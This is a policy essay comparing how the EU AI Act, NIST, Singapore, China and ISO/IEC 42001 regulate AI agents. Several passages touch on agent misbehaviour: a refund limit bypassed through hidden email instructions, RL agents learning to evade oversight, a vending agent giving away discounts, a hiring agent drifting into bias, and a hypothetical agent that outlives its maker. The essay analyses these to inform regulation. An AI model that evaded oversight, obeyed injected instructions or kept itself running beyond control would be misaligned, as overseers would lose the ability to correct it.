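Annex XIV of the EU AI Act mentions agents, but the annex only classifies the bodies that test AI systems. Companies that sell agents get their duties from provisions that lawmakers wrote before agents were common. Outside the EU, NIST adds supplements to a general framework, Singapore's government publishes a new framework for each kind of system, and China's regulators write a separate binding rule for each kind.

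### One text for every kind of AI

The European Commission holds that the AI Act already covers agents. Its help-site answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent usually contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system because it has some kind of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The answer also calls the Commission's regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, took the same position in April 2026, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

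AI agents fit the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) checks the definition element by element. The definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers agents that ask permission for every step as well as agents that never ask. It also says that a system's outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", as an agent's do when it makes a booking or a payment.

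Under the EU AI Act, classifying an agent as an AI system creates few duties by itself. If a small firm builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer has the duties in Chapter V. The small firm has the full set of duties for AI systems only if its agent is high-risk. Otherwise, its main duty is to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

The European Commission interprets that last duty broadly in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, 13 days before the duty took effect. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot know in advance whether the agent will meet a person, it must design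 the agent to disclose itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that the May draft of the guidelines already counted an exchange of actions, as well as words, as interaction.

Under this reading, an agent arranging a work trip must tell the hotel clerk that it is an AI and which traveller it is calling for. It may not have to tell the airline either fact if only software processes the booking form, because the agent has not interacted with a person. Utah's legislators narrowed their disclosure law to systems designed for conversation, while the Commission widened the EU's duty without amending the Act.

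The duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form similarly covers content that people will see but not an agent's intermediate steps, such as its notes comparing flights.

Interpretation has limited legal force. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act. A court could read "interact" more narrowly than the Commission does.

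### Standards that companies are still waiting for

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by the end of April 2025. They missed that date, which contributed to this year's postponement of the high-risk rules.

Nannini and colleagues describe the status of seven main standards in early 2026. The one on company quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The other six, on risk management, data, bias, accuracy, cybersecurity, and logging and human oversight, were still confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish the six most delayed drafts directly if they passed the enquiry vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

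Even on that timetable, companies would have a little under a year before the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports on a workshop that the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank supported by a law firm and member companies, held while the amendment was under discussion. Participants thought companies needed at least 12 months to build a new standard into their systems. They also wanted fixed dates, which the final law sets, because companies cannot plan around a deadline that depends on when the standards are ready.

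The drafts don't treat agents as a separate category, but parts of them are directly relevant to agents. The risk management draft requires providers to take into account how autonomous and adaptive their systems are. The cybersecurity standard has to address where to enforce limits on an agent's powers. For example, an online shop might let its agent refund up to €100. If this limit is only an instruction to the language model, a customer might get around it by arguing with the model or hiding a contrary instruction in an email. If the payment software blocks larger refunds, neither tactic works. Nannini and colleagues recommend the second design.

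Researchers have since published systematic catalogues of attacks on agents, but too late to inform the working drafts of early 2026. The Future Society, a think tank, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Outsiders can't easily check that prediction because the drafting is confidential.

The standards can only add detail to requirements already in the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that suit conventional AI but can easily fail for agents. Three matter most for a company that sells agents: that a system's properties are settled when it goes on sale, that its provider states a purpose for it, and that a person can step in before a decision does harm.

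### Properties settled at the time of sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this itself. The approach comes from product safety law and suits products that leave the factory finished.

Gardhouse and colleagues show how an AI agent differs from earlier systems with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and responded to requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. A later version with better models did substantially better in Anthropic's offices. The Wall Street Journal then tried the same system at its headquarters, with different people around it,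 and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Testing individual answers before sale would have missed most of this, because the losses came from many small decisions.

The Act requires a new assessment when a system has a "substantial modification" after sale. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider specified those changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

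For example, a company might sell employers a hiring agent that reads applications, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and sends rejections. These tasks make the agent a high-risk system. The table applies the rule to four later changes.

| Change after sale | Who made it | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters adjust the weight given to experience, within limits the provider tested and documented | The employer, as planned | No new assessment |
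| The provider replaces the language model with a newer one it had not planned for | The provider | New assessment, if the change affects compliance |
| An employer also uses the agent to choose staff for dismissal | The employer | New assessment; the employer takes over the provider's duties |
| The agent keeps notes on which candidates recruiters liked, and slowly starts to rank people with career gaps lower | Nobody | Probably a substantial modification, but with no clear date |

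Someone makes each of the first three changes on a particular date, so somebody can ask whether to repeat the assessment before going ahead. The fourth happens without anyone making it, and it has no particular date. If the agent at first recommends interviews for 30% of applicants with career gaps, and this share falls by half a percentage point a week, it will be 20% after 20 weeks. Nobody looking at one week's applications could tell a fall of half a point from chance.

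Nugteren calls this a gap in the Act, because the definition treats modifications as separate events and an agent may adapt continuously. Nugteren asks the Commission for guidance on when an agent's own learning counts. One workable reading compares the agent's present behaviour with the first assessment rather than with its behaviour the week before. The definition supports this reading because it refers to what the provider foresaw in that assessment. On this reading, the hiring agent was modified at some point in the 20 weeks, and the practical problem is noticing it.

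The Orange Book's Rating Maintenance Phase could rely on the manufacturer's own reviewers to catch changes, because a programmer had to make each one. A hiring agent's behaviour can change without a programmer, so its provider needs another way to find changes, such as running the same 1,000 test applications every week and comparing the rankings with the original ones. The provider could also save dated copies of the agent's notes to find out when the behaviour changed and restore an earlier copy.

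Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and keep logs. A provider that can't trace the drift can't show that the agent still performs as assessed, or explain why it doesn't. The finding covers only untraceable drift, so an agent with saved notes and regular tests could pass. An agent that forgets everything after each task could also pass, though it would lose some of its usefulness. The finding has had no legal effect so far, because the high-risk requirements don't yet apply.

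An agent whose performance drifts faces a harsher result under the AI Act than Google's car did under the vehicle standards. Google could not certify a car without a brake pedal, however well it braked, but the pedal requirement was incidental to safety. The requirement for consistent performance is close to the purpose of the AI Act, so an agent that fails it may deserve to. The rule is not outdated in this case, and the drafters would probably have wanted to keep a drifting agent off the market.

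### A purpose stated in advance

Classifying AI systems by intended purpose was already difficult with general-purpose models. It is harder with agents because they choose their own steps. A shopping agent, for example, might apply for store credit.

As Nugteren explains, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification address part of this. If several linked components together serve a high-risk purpose, the provider must assess them as one system. A company therefore cannot split its hiring agent into three, with one extracting facts from applications, one scoring them and one writing to the candidates, and argue that the first merely processes text.

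This reading still applies only if some part of the arrangement has a listed purpose, and it doesn't cover agents that different companies control. If job applicants use their own agents to write applications and negotiate interview times with the employer's agent, the outcome depends on the agents on both sides, but no provider has assessed them together.

Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo have proposed a "Risk Jump", under which any system above a certain degree of autonomy would be high-risk whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would not treat autonomy as a yes-or-no question. Systems differ in whether they act only when prompted or start actions later on their own, and in what they can access, such as a search engine or a bank account. Both are easier to check than a provider's stated intentions.

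Nugteren suggests that the Commission could draw on the idea when it adds uses to Annex III by delegated act. That could work within the annex's eight existing areas, but a threshold for agents of every kind would need a new law.

### A person who can step in

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to notice malfunctions, understand what the system can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so the Act does not require a person to approve every step.

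The drafters still seem to have pictured a system that makes a recommendation and a person who considers it. An overseer can disregard a low score for a candidate, but can reverse less if an agent has already sent the rejection and offered the interview to somebody else.

Requiring a person to approve every action restores human oversight in theory, but the requests can quickly become too numerous to review. Suppose a hiring agent handles 300 applications a day and takes five actions on each. At ten seconds per approval, the overseer would spend more than four hours a day approving actions, and would probably stop reading the requests well before the end. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about identity systems for agents, warns of this "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until the person approves one. Users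 who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, so a record of their approval is weak evidence that they reviewed the action.

Nannini and colleagues add that agents trained by reinforcement learning may learn to evade oversight. For instance, if training rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, pausing for a human reduces its reward.

Two alternatives look more realistic. A person can approve a plan before the agent starts. According to the NIST post, model developers are working on this under the name "flight plans". A provider can also let the agent read files freely and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a rejection or paying an invoice. Both fit the text of Article 14, because it requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk. The assumption about human oversight is therefore easier to adapt to agents through interpretation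 than the assumption about fixed properties.

### Who answers for an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the institutions behind the Act as much as its wording. They first object that the Act relies on industry to regulate itself. Providers have wide discretion, and companies help write the standards and codes they will follow, which could weaken the limits on agents. Supervision is also divided between national authorities and the AI Office, and an agent can fall under both, which may delay action. Finally, supervising agents takes technical expertise and money that governments struggle to provide.

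The 2026 amendment eased the second problem only where one corporate group makes both the model and the agent. Where a small firm builds an agent on a large company's model, Gardhouse and colleagues see a "many-hands problem", in which the model developer, the agent's provider and the business using the agent each know part of what happened, and the Act relies on them to inform one another.

The Act divides incident reporting in the same way. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to a national authority. Nugteren points out that when agents from several companies contribute to an accident, each company reports only what its own logs contain.

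Research cited by Nugteren suggests that assigning blame is hard even with complete logs. An AI system asked to identify which agent had caused a task to fail was right 53.5% of the time and found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15–30% of them.

Nugteren also cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, while either model alone did so in less than 3%. The original paper concerns adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, so it is stronger evidence about misuse than about accidents between well-meaning agents, but it does show that testing each model separately can miss a danger. Nugteren recommends piloting verifiable identifiers for agents and shared records of their interactions before writing them into a standard.

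### The case against a separate category

Participants in the CIPL workshop opposed defining agents in the Act and giving them their own chapter. They argued first that a separate definition would add nothing, because a system that performs an action has necessarily made some decision, and the Act's definition of an AI system already includes decisions. It would also oblige developers to work out whether a product was a model, an agent, a system or several of these at once, and any doubt about the answer would extend to every duty that depended on it. Finally, a definition based on the technology of 2026 would soon need revising, and might raise doubts about whether the Act covered later kinds of system.

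The Commission's help site supports the second argument. It says that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurred.

The first argument supports less than the participants suggest, because hardly anyone disputes that agents fall within the definition. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most do, and criticise the duties that follow. Lawmakers could repair those duties without defining an agent, for example by requiring regular retesting of any high-risk system whose behaviour changes with use, or a person's approval before any such system takes an action it cannot reverse. Both rules would also apply to a later kind of system with the same property. The CIPL recommendation allows this approach, since it accepts new technology-specific definitions where they are demonstrably necessary for a distinct kind of risk.

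### NIST's framework and its supplements

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and contains no risk classes. It sets out four functions for organisations: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where and how they use a system and whom it could harm), measure the risks, and manage them. A company can do all four for a spam filter, a chatbot or an agent.

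NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is too general to give much specific help, so NIST adds profiles that apply its four functions to a particular technology or sector. The generative AI profile of July 2024 names 12 risks, such as confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. NIST can add or replace a profile without revising the framework, as with the protection profiles of the Common Criteria, but a laboratory can't certify a product against a NIST profile.

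NIST's recent work on agents has begun with security and identity. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked the public how agents differ from other software and how existing identity standards might need adapting. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

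The August post, which draws on those comments, argues that most of the problems are old ones. People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents keys that never expire and give far more access than the task requires. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for, with narrow, short-lived permissions. The traveller's agent would get a credential instead of an airline password, and the credential would allow it to buy one ticket below a set price and expire at the end of the week. Existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one app limited access to another, provide much of what a business needs to do this. Consumers are harder to protect, because a shop has no control over its customers' agents.

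*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series, followed on 27 October. That is a respectable speed for a standards agency, but so far the project has produced advice and questions, and its planned guidance is still to come.

Agent identity also solves only part of the problem. Readers of the August post commented that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does once there, and that an authorised agent may later change tools or hand work to another agent. The hiring agent's permissions would still be valid while it learned to reject people with career gaps.

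Other bodies are writing narrower technical standards. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols, is working on a way for automated programs to prove their identity cryptographically to the websites they visit (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). This could help when an agent fills in a form that no person reads, a case the EU's disclosure duty does not cover.

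### Singapore's series of frameworks

Singapore's government issued a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It published a second framework, for generative AI, in May 2024 and a third, for agentic AI, in January 2026. All three are voluntary, and the later two supplement the first.

The agentic framework has four parts. First, organisations should assess the risks beforehand and limit what an agent can do and access. Second, they should make people meaningfully accountable, in particular by choosing the points at which an agent must get approval. Third, they should put technical controls in place and test the agent before and after release. Fourth, they should train and inform its users. The framework also warns, as Nugteren notes, that when several agents interact, one agent's mistake can quickly spread to the others.

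These recommendations address the difficulties that agents cause under the EU Act more directly than anything in the Act. The recommendation on choosing approval points, for example, deals with consent fatigue. Officials could be this specific because the framework creates no duties, so a badly drawn definition of an agent would not lead to fines. That also means companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

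Publishing a new document for each type of AI system also leaves companies to decide which one applies. An agent contains a generative model, so its developer needs at least two of the three frameworks. Where the frameworks overlap, the developer has to work out which advice is current.

### China's separate rules

Chinese regulators have written binding rules for one type of service after another. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or altered text, images, sound and video) in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. That December the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed rules for services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users.

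The deep synthesis rules show how quickly a rule written for one type of AI can need a successor. Regulators published them in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules covered chatbots in principle, because their definition included generated text, but most of their duties concerned labelling and the tracing of fakes. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for generative AI with further duties, including some on training data.

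Because the regulators moved quickly, the April draft included a requirement that no developer of a large model could meet, which was to guarantee that its training data were accurate. The final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempts organisations that don't offer their services to the public in China. The regulators called the rules "interim measures", which suggests they expected to revise them.

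The rules also accumulate, so a video app that recommends clips, some with an AI presenter reading a generated script, has to consider at least four of them. Regulators have limited the duplication by using the same procedures for several rules. For example, providers of generative services that can influence public opinion register their algorithms in the system set up under the recommendation rules, so each new rule does not need its own system.

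This method does not fully cover agents that take actions. The generative AI measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public. They cover the message an agent writes to a hotel, but the booking itself is not content in any ordinary sense. Like the disclosure laws in Europe and Utah, the measures were written with chatbots in mind.

### ISO/IEC 42001: rules for the organisation

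ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls from an annex and explain any it leaves out, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation.

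The standard's requirements don't depend on what the AI does. If a certified company replaces its chatbot with an agent, it has to assess the agent's risks and effects in the same way, and no committee has to revise the standard first. Of the texts compared here, this one is the least likely to become outdated.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also the easiest standard to satisfy with a poor product. The certificate means that a company follows a process, and a company could carefully assess a dangerous agent, record its reasons and release it while still following that process. This partly explains why the EU is writing its own standard on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, while the EU AI Act requires a provider to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The CIPL workshop noted that companies already certified under ISO standards will have to map them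 onto the EU requirements, and gave this as one reason for a long transition.

### The day a new type appears

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 provides a rough test of how quickly each method produces a text for a new type of system. The table measures time from that date.

| Approach | What applies on the first day | First final text on generative AI in effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU: one neutral law (binding) | The bans and the disclosure duty; high-risk duties only if the purpose is on the list | August 2025, after 32 months |
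| NIST: general framework with profiles (voluntary) | The four general functions | July 2024, after 20 months |
| Singapore: a framework for each type (voluntary) | Earlier frameworks, as general advice | May 2024, after 18 months |
| China: a rule for each type (binding) | Any earlier rule whose definition happens to fit | August 2023, after 8 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | The certified company's own assessment process | None needed |

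The second column describes each method as it works now that its general text is in place. The EU had no AI Act in 2022, so its 32 months include the time lawmakers needed to finish the whole law. The Commission interpreted an existing duty for agents within about two years of the Act's entry into force. That is slower than China's first response to ChatGPT, but companies did not have to wait for the Commission's guidelines, because the general duty applied to agents from the day it took effect.

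China's method has the opposite strengths. There may be no suitable rule for a new service at launch, but regulators can write one within months, with duties that fit the service. This requires a regulator that can issue binding rules without a parliamentary vote, so the EU would find it hard to replace its own method with China's.

Suppose someone releases an AI agent that rents its own servers, finds paying customers and keeps running after the company that built it has closed. The EU's definition of an AI system would cover it, and one of China's rules might too. But the duties in both fall on a provider or on a business using the system, and the three voluntary texts are addressed to organisations. Nobody would be left to disclose, assess or register anything, except perhaps the firm that rents out the servers. All five texts were written on the assumption that someone is responsible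 for the system, just as the American vehicle standards were written on the assumption that a car has a human driver.
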